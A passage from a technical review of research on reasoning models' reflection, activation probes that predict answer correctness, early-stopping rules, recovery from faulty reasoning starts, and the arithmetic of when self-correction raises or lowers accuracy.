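| Accuracy of the first candidate | 73.3% | 62.1% | 88.5% | 69.2% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 73.8% | 64.2% | 89.0% | 75.1% | 94.7% |

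Reflection removed about 40% of the errors on MATH and about 2% on AIME 2024. Some of the gain on MATH and Olympiad Bench may come from mistakes in extracting the answers. Answers in these two sets are often expressions, while AIME answers are whole numbers, so the extractor has more chances on MATH and Olympiad Bench to record an incomplete result as a wrong first answer.

All eight models in Kang and colleagues' study spent fewer tokens reflecting on MATH than on the harder AIME 2024. Reflection still took up a larger share of their tokens on MATH, mainly because they reached a first answer much sooner. All but gpt-oss-20b and the smallest DeepSeek distillation also produced more candidate answers on easier problems. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, and that reflection is therefore poorly matched to difficulty. The first claim holds for the share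 of tokens and, with those two exceptions, the number of candidates, but not for the total amount of reflection. Checking more often where checks succeed more often also isn't clearly a mistake.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Models trained on long, reflective traces do better, which is odd if reflection repairs so few answers. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues took successful traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets from them, cutting the traces after the first candidate answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one with the least.

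Training on traces with more reflection still produced better models. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting each trace at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

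Those traces mostly repeat a right answer, so they may offer few examples of how to repair a wrong one. A second experiment addressed this by varying the share of traces with a repair from none to all. It used about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that contained a repair and one in which every candidate was right. The probability that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning had an effect similar to the first experiment's. It improved first answers by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in another, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

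### Reading correctness from the activations

A model that keeps confirming a right answer might already encode that the answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested this on five DeepSeek distillations and QwQ-32B, another open-weight reasoning model. They split each trace wherever the model wrote a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", then merged the pieces so that each contained one intermediate answer. They trained a small probe to predict whether that answer was right, using the last layer's activations at the last token of the piece.

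The probes were well calibrated on problems like those in their training data. The expected calibration error was below 0.1 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, and the highest was 0.14. Their discrimination depended on the kind of problem. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic questions.

Calibration also transferred badly to harder problems. When the researchers applied this model's MATH probe to AIME, the AUROC was still 0.76 but the calibration error rose to 0.28. An engineer who set a stopping threshold on MATH could not assume it would correspond to the same accuracy on AIME.

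Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning to about 69% halfway through and 74% just before the end, and it peaked at 79%. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would score almost as well as the probe's peak. AUROC also rose as the answer approached, which is better evidence of a signal.

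But the model had usually stated an answer before the probe predicted whether the next one would be correct. It gave about seven intermediate answers per MATH problem, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that most of them repeated the one before. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether the previous answer was correct. Testing it only on the reasoning before the first intermediate answer would show how well it can predict correctness before the model has stated any answer.

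### A prediction after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed much earlier in the reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. David trained linear probes on the activations after the first few tokens of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. After only four tokens, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84. A predictor based on the length so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

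Four tokens hold only a few words, such as "Okay, so I", so the probe is probably detecting how difficult the problem is. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor based only on whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was lower within each group than on both groups combined, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones.

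David also limited answers to 512 tokens. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B took about 2,500 tokens on average to reach its first candidate answer on MATH, and its final accuracy was 97.4%. Many of the failures on hard problems in David's tests were therefore probably answers cut off at the limit, and the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be short.

His warning about selection applies to any study that compares early and late reasoning. Within each difficulty group, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant as the reasoning went on. The probe seemed to get worse overall because the sample changed. Only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at 512 tokens, and most of the easy problems had dropped out.

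*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* separates difficulty from correctness by also comparing different answers to the same question. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

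### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama distillation's reasoning early. They took the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a threshold as the final answer. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 reduced token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, a difference of two problems out of 500. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token use. So the model often continues reasoning after it reaches a right answer, and the probe can identify many of those cases.

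Other stopping rules use less information about whether an answer is correct. Kang and colleagues trained one small model to detect when a candidate answer appears and another to predict from the question whether reflection is likely to help. Reasoning stops at the third candidate if reflection is likely to help, and at the first otherwise.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, paused the model each time it wrote "Wait" and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They ended the reasoning when it chose the top label. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a probe to predict which multiple-choice option the model would finally choose, and stopped the reasoning when the probe's confidence was high.

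| Stopping signal | Model | Test | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a right answer | Llama distillation, 8B | MATH | 24% | 88.6% to 88.2% |
| Appearance of a candidate | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 24.5% | 84.7% to 81.8% |
| Stated confidence | QwQ-32B | Four mathematics sets and GPQA | 19% | 76.8% to 79.2% |
| Stated confidence | Qwen3-32B | Same | 19% | 80.3% to 81.3% |
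| Stated confidence | Qwen distillation, 32B | Same | 24% | 66.8% to 67.4% |
| Probe for the final choice | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | MMLU | 68% | keeps 97% of accuracy |
| Probe for the final choice | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | GPQA | 50% | keeps 97% of accuracy |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU is the broad exam mentioned earlier. The rows cover different models and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The accuracy gains from stated confidence are small and could be due to chance, since two of the five test sets have only 30 problems each. For Qwen3-8B, a loss of 2.9 points means about a fifth more wrong answers, which is a large increase for using a quarter fewer tokens.

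It is surprising that stated confidence works at all, given how overconfident models are about finished work. On AIME 2024, most judgements were already at "highly likely" or above, so lowering the threshold from "highly likely" to "very good chance" changed almost nothing. The useful distinction seems to be between "almost certain" and everything below it. Stopping at "highly likely" reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 70.0%. The method also paused the model about 55 times per AIME problem, which adds computation not counted in the token savings.

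Every such rule can also stop a model that was about to correct itself. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calls this a premature exit, and notes that a model may give the same wrong answer for several steps while still exploring the problem. A repeated answer is therefore an unreliable sign that the reasoning has finished.

### When a model changes course by itself

DeepSeek-R1 became known for "aha moments", in which a model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and then finds the answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes of approach in over a million traces. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They used GPT-4o to label the traces, and only 6.31% were labelled as containing a real change of approach.

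The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered correctly in 2.57% of traces where it changed course and 16.44% of the others. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% when the model changed course and 32.7% when it did not. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced this gap from 18 points to about 8, so much of it arose because the model changes course more often on problems it tends to fail.

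Even the remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. Similarly, people who visit a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't. To measure the effect, researchers would have to take traces at the point where the model changes course and compare the results when it is allowed to do so with the results when it is prevented.

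d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also asked whether changes of course help when the model is uncertain, measured by how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. On mathematics, the gap was 22.9 points in the more certain 80% of traces and 7.4 points in the least certain 20%. In the uncertain group, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after allowing for the problem. Uncertainty therefore made spontaneous changes look less harmful but did not make them reliably helpful.

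Reconsideration worked better when prompted. The researchers ran each problem again with an added line telling the model to reconsider and think step by step. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 0.322 to 0.406. Out of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The model therefore corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about the same share of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Performance on crosswords improved by only 0.45 points.

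The gain was larger on problems where the first attempt was uncertain. This makes sense if uncertain attempts are more often wrong, because fewer right answers can then be changed to wrong ones. However, prompted reconsideration is a second full attempt, so it provides little evidence about how models change their approach within a single trace. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a second attempt prompted only to work step by step, which might have produced some of the same gain.

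Boppana and colleagues provide evidence from much larger models that written changes of course are more than a habit of style. They looked at the DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU in which their probe was at least 90% confident of the final choice throughout. In those traces, 2.0% of steps were a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a step back, compared with 4.5% in the other traces, so the model changed course about twice as often when its answer was less settled. But the probe's prediction sometimes shifted before the written change of course and sometimes after it, depending on the model and the test set.

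### Recovering from a bad start

In the studies so far, the model made its own mistakes, so a failure to recover may only mean that the problem was hard. Researchers can better control for difficulty by inserting a mistake themselves. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how the model's own early mistakes related to its final answers. On AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation sometimes solved, its final accuracy was 40 percentage points lower when the first stretch of reasoning pointed to a wrong answer.

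They then took correct solutions, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. Each model had to continue from this text as though it were its own reasoning. The distillation's accuracy was 94.8% after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one, compared with 71.4% and 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. The distillation wrote only about 1,100 tokens after the altered version, barely more than after the correct one, so it seems to have accepted the working with little checking.

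Larger models may recover better from a faulty start. Liao and colleagues built a test of 53 hard problems, each with a faulty start to the reasoning from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower (about two to six problems) than when they started from scratch. The score of the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not drop. The closed models could not take the same test because their interfaces don't let researchers insert text into the model's reasoning.

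Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared how well models notice bad reasoning with how well they recover from it. They tested DeepSeek distillations with 7 to 70 billion parameters on several kinds of bad reasoning, including reasoning about a different question. When asked whether such a passage addressed the question, the larger models were almost always right. But when the researchers inserted the same passage into a model's own reasoning, accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original level.

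After short irrelevant openings, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model and found some kind of re-evaluation in 29 of them. The model was checking its work without noticing that it was working on the wrong question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage contained errors or addressed a slightly altered question at full length. Even then, accuracy was at most about half of what the model achieved from scratch.

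### An unused verdict, or a signal the model cannot use?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information. The probe may instead extract information that the model cannot use, a possibility that also applies to probes on the prompt.

Early stopping can save tokens without detecting whether an answer is correct, because a stopping rule needs to detect only that the answer won't change. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a probe to recognise when the model has reached its final answer, without using correctness labels. *Prune to Probe* (2026) briefly disturbs the model's activations to test whether its decision is stable, and warns against using its signals to verify answers.

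A model that keeps checking after it reaches a right answer may also be using the signal reasonably. Suppose it is 85% sure of its answer, and more checking would correct a fifth of its errors without making any right answers wrong. Checking then adds 3 percentage points to its expected accuracy (0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03). Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize the extra tokens, so it does little to train a model to stop.

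Intervening on the signal is a more direct test. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tiny model of 3 million parameters, trained on a game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 can lead to a dead end, while 10 × 50 − 75 works. In this game, researchers can tell exactly when the target has become unreachable and the model needs to go back.

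By the end of a reasoning trace, probes predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.94. But pushing the activations in the "correct" direction did not reliably help. In one of the best cases, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. Yuan and colleagues also found no consistent gain when they steered two larger instruction-tuned models (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026).

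These failures are weaker evidence than they appear. A signal that the model is on the right track need not contain the next step, so changing the signal may not improve the reasoning. If a model uses such a signal, though, pushing it towards "wrong" should make the model backtrack more, and pushing it towards "right" should make it stop sooner. Nwadike and colleagues found changes in length and backtracking, but no consistent pattern that went with better reasoning. That counts somewhat against the idea that this model acts on the signal. However, the model is very small and learned when to backtrack by imitating a search program.

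The inserted passages are the clearest case of models not using a judgement they could make. When asked, the larger distillations could tell that a passage addressed the wrong question, yet they followed it. But the question indicated what to look for, so the models may not have made the judgement until they were asked. The same models were much worse at spotting errors in reasoning that addressed the right question, and they did better at solving the problems from scratch than at judging the faulty solutions. For ordinary mistakes, much of the trouble therefore seems to be that models don't notice the errors and so can't act on them.

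A stronger experiment would use a full-sized reasoning model and several attempts at the same problem. It would compare right and wrong candidate answers that the model had repeated equally often. If a probe could still tell them apart, it would be detecting more than the problem's difficulty or whether the model had settled on an answer. Researchers could then strengthen and weaken that signal and measure whether the model checks wrong answers more and right answers less.

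## When a second attempt gains more than it loses

A user can also ask a model to review a finished answer. This raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong, which is why the same kind of revision can help one model and harm another.

### Repairs and losses

Let p be the model's initial accuracy on a set of N problems, c its correction rate and γ its corruption rate. Revision repairs c(1−p)N wrong answers and spoils γpN right ones. Dividing the difference by N gives

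change in accuracy = (1−p)c − pγ

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any set of problems on which someone has graded both answers. The change is zero when (1−p)c = pγ, which rearranges to

p = c/(c+γ)

This is the break-even accuracy. Revising every answer raises accuracy if the model starts below it and lowers accuracy if the model starts above it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for eleven models by asking each question a second time. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who inserted unhelpful passages into models' reasoning.) Their "Critique Score" is c, and their "Confidence Level" is 1−γ, the share of right answers that stay right. Both are frequencies, and neither involves asking the model how confident it is. Two of their models, both long obsolete, illustrate the arithmetic on GSM8K:

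| | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| Correction rate c | 0.449 | 0.239 |
| Corruption rate γ | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| Break-even accuracy | 0.844 | 0.882 |
| Repaired, per 1,000 problems | 130 | 15 |
| Spoiled, per 1,000 problems | 59 | 30 |
| Accuracy after revision | 78.1% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy even though it changed right answers to wrong ones at less than half Llama's rate, because it started with 936 right answers and only 64 wrong ones. If it had started at Llama's initial accuracy and changed answers in each direction at the same rates as before, it would have gained 4.7 points. A model with Llama's rates and GPT-4 Turbo's initial accuracy would have lost 4.9 points. So a loss after revision doesn't by itself show that a model judges its answers badly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate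 effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

The higher a model's initial accuracy, p, the harder it is for a second attempt to break even. To do so, the share of wrong answers it corrects, c, must equal the share of right answers it spoils, γ, multiplied by p/(1−p). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error.

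Yang and colleagues also propose a single score that is meant to remove the effect of initial accuracy. In terms of the two rates, it equals 0.5 + c/(2p) − γ/(2(1−p)), so it still depends on the initial accuracy, p. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.38, but the same rates would give 0.61 at Llama's initial accuracy. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative.

Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In an example Reitich takes from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen, so its correction rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

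Even graded pairs of answers can mislead, because an answer counts as wrong if the grading software can't read it. When the first answer is cut off or badly formatted and the second is readable, revision can seem to have corrected a mistake. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found that revision appeared to raise Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 of those points came from problems where both answers were readable. When the researchers forced a readable answer from the same written reasoning, the gain was 5.3 points. The true effect of revision is therefore uncertain, but most of the apparent gain came from differences in format.

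### Where judgement comes in

Suppose a model ignores its first answer and tries the problem again. In the multiplication example, where the success rate is 0.6, the second attempt changes 24% of all answers from wrong to right (0.4 × 0.6) and 24% from right to wrong (0.6 × 0.4), so accuracy stays at 0.6. The same is true at any success rate s, because both changes occur with probability s(1−s). A correction rate above zero is therefore not evidence that a model has found its errors.

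To gain from a second attempt of the same quality, the model has to treat its wrong answers differently from its right ones. If it changes only the answers it flags as doubtful, each rate is a product of two probabilities:

c = (chance of flagging a wrong answer) × (chance of repairing it once flagged)

γ = (chance of flagging a right answer) × (chance of spoiling it once flagged)

In the multiplication example, the model could check the last digit of each answer. If done correctly, this check never flags a right answer. If it catches half of the wrong answers and the model redoes those from scratch, c is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and γ is zero. Accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.72, even though the model is no better at multiplying the second time.

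*MatSciBench (2025)*, a test of reasoning in materials science, traced 69.6% of the cases where self-correction made a correct answer wrong to the model finding a problem that wasn't there. Rounding mistakes, new calculation errors and other causes accounted for the rest.

Chen and colleagues use this split to work out how selective the flagging must be. Call the chance of repairing a flagged wrong answer r and the chance of spoiling a flagged right answer d. Revising only flagged answers then pays if

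(chance of flagging a wrong answer) / (chance of flagging a right answer) > p·d / ((1−p)·r)

In one of their simulated cases, p is 0.74, r is 0.28 and d is 0.96. The right-hand side is 9.8, so the model must flag wrong answers at almost ten times the rate it flags right ones. A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.80, higher than most of the AUROCs for stated confidence in earlier sections, raised accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points, whatever the threshold. A strict enough threshold can meet the condition, but then the model flags so few answers that accuracy hardly changes.

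The number of possible answers also affects whether a second attempt helps. On a yes-or-no question, changing the answer always corrects a wrong one and spoils a right one, so the result depends entirely on how accurately the model flags its wrong answers. On an open question, a model can correctly flag an answer as wrong and still fail to produce the right one.

The overall correction rate doesn't show whether a model is weak at detecting its errors or at repairing them. Llama's rate of 0.449 could mean that it detected half of its errors and repaired 90% of those, or that it detected 90% and repaired half of those. It would need better judgement in the first case and better problem-solving in the second.

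### Why urging criticism raises both rates

A prompt such as "Are you sure?" contains no information about which answers are wrong. It can make a model more willing to doubt its answers, right and wrong alike, so c and γ should rise together.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B with three prompts. The neutral one repeated the question. The reassuring one told the model that its answer was probably correct and asked it to refine it. The critical one asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The final accuracies for the reassuring and critical prompts follow from the identity:

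| Test set (initial accuracy) | Prompt | c | γ | Break-even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (71.0%) | Reassuring | 0.329 | 0.065 | 0.84 | 75.9% |
| | Neutral | 0.449 | 0.083 | 0.84 | 78.1% |
| | Critical | 0.479 | 0.223 | 0.68 | 69.1% |
| MMLU (62.2%) | Reassuring | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 62.3% |
| | Neutral | 0.131 | 0.051 | 0.72 | 64.0% |
| | Critical | 0.260 | 0.289 | 0.47 | 54.1% |
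| BoolQ (62.3%) | Reassuring | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.70 | 63.2% |
| | Neutral | 0.298 | 0.140 | 0.68 | 64.8% |
| | Critical | 0.623 | 0.454 | 0.58 | 57.5% |

Both rates rise from the reassuring prompt to the critical one on every test set. The critical prompt repaired the most errors but still lowered accuracy each time. On GSM8K, switching from the neutral prompt to the critical one repaired about 9 more answers per 1,000 problems and spoiled about 99 more. This makes sense if the model first changes the answers it has most reason to doubt, so that further pressure mostly changes answers that were right. The prompts may also have changed how well the model repaired the answers it doubted, and these figures don't separate that from their effect on which answers it doubted.

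Training can lead a model to change almost every answer, right or wrong. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B only on examples where the first answer was wrong, it corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers on BoolQ but changed 98.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had learned to swap yes and no, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. After fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with right and wrong first answers, revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%, compared with 63.6% to 63.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

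Models from 2026 show a similar trade-off. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models choose among four designs for a computer system. A deliberately flawed simulator recommended one design, and its recommendation was right in half of the problems. When told to check the simulator's code before choosing, GPT-5.6 Sol overturned more of the wrong recommendations (59 of 87, up from 34) but kept fewer of the right ones (60 of 87, down from 76).

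A prompt can do better if it explains how to tell the cases apart. In a smaller test, the researchers asked models to check whether the flaw affected all the designs equally, and warned them not to reject a recommendation just because a flaw existed. Models then kept 59 of 60 right recommendations instead of 53, and overturned 38 of 60 wrong ones instead of 36. A second batch gave similar results. The improvement on wrong recommendations is small enough to be chance, but the models did not overturn more right ones to achieve it.

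### Choosing which problems to revise

A gate can avoid some losses by leaving the safest answers alone. Suppose Llama's 1,000 GSM8K problems fall into two halves, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.47, and that c and γ are the same in both:

| | Easier half | Harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 475 | 235 |
| Repaired | 11 | 119 |
| Spoiled | 39 | 20 |
| Right after revision | 447 | 334 |

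Revising everything gives 781 right answers, or 78.1%. Revising only the harder half gives 80.9% and needs half as many extra calls.

If the model can repair only 5% of its errors in the harder half, revision there lowers accuracy, because it repairs about 13 answers and spoils about 20. The gate still finds 265 of the 290 errors, but the model can't fix most of them. For a problem with success rate s, revision raises expected accuracy only if s is below c/(c+γ), where c and γ are the rates at which the model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones on that kind of problem. A gate therefore needs to predict both whether an answer is wrong and whether the model can repair it.

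Reitich found a possible real case on GSM8K of an extra step lowering accuracy on the hardest problems. In that step, one model chose between two answers written by another. Problems with six or more sentences had the lowest initial accuracy, at 53.7%, and were the only group whose accuracy fell, to 51.5%. A gate that selected the hardest group would have picked the wrong one. However, the loss was only three answers out of 134, and Reitich chose sentence count after comparing six features.

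*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) measured flagging and repair of errors separately in four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When a database check flagged an error and supplied the correct value, the models repaired it 80% to 97% of the time. But the check caught only 19% of errors in formation energy. A second check, which flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed, caught 94% to 95% of errors in answers from which the software could extract a value, but accuracy did not improve.

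Polat and colleagues give two reasons for this result. The second check did not supply a correct value, and only 46% of flagged answers were right after another attempt. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers, so it hardly separated that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Stronger models' errors might be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors more often lay in the setup or logic. If so, c would fall as p rises, and revision would help less because there would be fewer errors to repair and each would be harder to fix. But this pattern does not hold for every model. In Hwang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra started with 153 right answers out of 174, repaired 14 of its 21 errors and spoiled only one right answer. Its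 break-even accuracy was 0.99. The review turn let models open files they had skipped, so some of these repairs may have come from reading those files.

### Why pooled rates can mislead

The two rates describe a model, a prompt and a set of problems together. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in Hwang and colleagues' test, repaired 17 answers and spoiled 15. Its pooled rates were c = 0.20 and γ = 0.17, which suggests that review makes little difference. Splitting the problems gives a different picture:

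| GPT-5.6 Terra | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 87 of 87 | 0 | 15 |
| Recommendation wrong | 2 of 87 | 17 | 0 |

Review would have lowered the score by about 17 points if the simulator's recommendation had always been sound, and raised it by about 20 if the recommendation had always been wrong. The pooled result therefore depends on the researchers' choice to use an even mix of sound and wrong recommendations. The 174 attempts cover only 58 distinct problems, with three attempts at each.

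Reitich tested how much this matters for prediction. Mistral answered arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then answered them again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Because the help came from another model, this isn't intrinsic self-correction, but gains and losses are counted the same way. Reitich estimated the rates on two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third.

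One pooled pair of rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same, about as well as separate rates for each level. When the new set contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points with pooled rates and 3.8 points with separate ones. Errors at different levels had partly cancelled out in the original mix. The drawback of separate rates is that each is estimated from fewer problems.

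### Repeating the revision

If c and γ stay the same in every round, the accuracy after round t follows from the accuracy before it:

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1−γ) + (1−pₜ₋₁)c

Write p* for the break-even accuracy c/(c+γ). Subtracting p* from both sides gives

pₜ − p* = (1−c−γ)(pₜ₋₁ − p*)

so each round multiplies the distance from p* by the same factor. After t rounds,

pₜ = p* + (1−c−γ)ᵗ(p₀ − p*)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula in their own notation. Unless the model never changes an answer or always reverses whether it is right, accuracy approaches the break-even point from whichever side it starts. The earlier GSM8K rates give these predictions:

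| Round | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Limit | 84.4% | 88.2% |

Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but accuracy that starts above it falls towards it. They observed this when they repeatedly asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K. The formula also explains why using correct-answer labels makes self-correction look better than it is. If the labels stop revision once an answer is right, γ is zero and the limit is 100% for any constant c above zero, even if the model is only guessing.

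Constant rates are a strong assumption. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and in each round it has a 90% chance of repairing each of 50 of them and no chance of repairing the rest. The first round repairs about 45, so c is 0.45. Only 5 of the remaining 55 errors are repairable, so the second round repairs 4 or 5 and c falls to about 0.08. The formula keeps c at 0.45 and would predict about 25 repairs in that round.

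Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds, and the formula closely matched the model's measured accuracy. When they changed the initial accuracy by supplying right or wrong first answers, accuracy still approached the same final value. This result is weaker support, because it would also occur if each problem had its own fixed rates and the pooled rates changed from round to round.

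In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 and Claude kept repairing errors through the third round, by which point they had fixed 68% and 61% of them. DeepSeek stopped improving after the first round, at 20%. Its correction rate on the remaining errors must have dropped close to zero, so a forecast based on its first round would have been too high.

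## What experiments on self-correction have found

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains, and in October 2023 Huang and colleagues traced some of them to the use of an answer key. GPT-4 got 95.5% of 200 GSM8K problems right at first. Its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of reviewing and revising its answers, and to 89.0% after a second. When the researchers used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

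The two runs differed mainly in how answers were chosen for revision. Reitich works out the counts for the labelled run, in which the 191 answers that were already right could not be revised. The rise to 195 therefore means that GPT-4 corrected four of its nine errors. If it made the same four corrections in two rounds without labels, it must also have changed 17 right answers to wrong ones to end up with 178 right. On that reading, GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes but couldn't tell which answers contained them. Huang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and call the failure to judge correctness the fundamental issue.

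Labels make any method look good, though. With labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each, repairing 57% of its errors in up to two rounds. Blind guessing among the untried options would repair 50%, because the first guess is right a quarter of the time and, when it isn't, the second is right a third of the time. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5% and repaired only 19% of its errors, which is worse than guessing, probably because GPT-4 usually kept its answer. Guessing doesn't help on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, so the four repairs there are stronger evidence of self-correction. But GPT-4's answers varied between attempts, and a plain retry might have fixed some of the nine errors too.

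The fall from 191 to 183 right answers also may not be statistically significant. The published totals don't determine how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, and depending on those counts the p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.17.

All four models that Huang and colleagues tested became less accurate on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA when they tried to correct their answers without being told whether those answers were right. Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems leads the model to switch to another option. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo got only one fewer problem right out of 200 on GSM8K when the prompt asked it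 just to verify and explain its answer.

### What revision has to beat

To be worth using, revision also has to improve accuracy more than other uses of the extra model calls would. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, which included a second round of criticism. Voting reached 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine.

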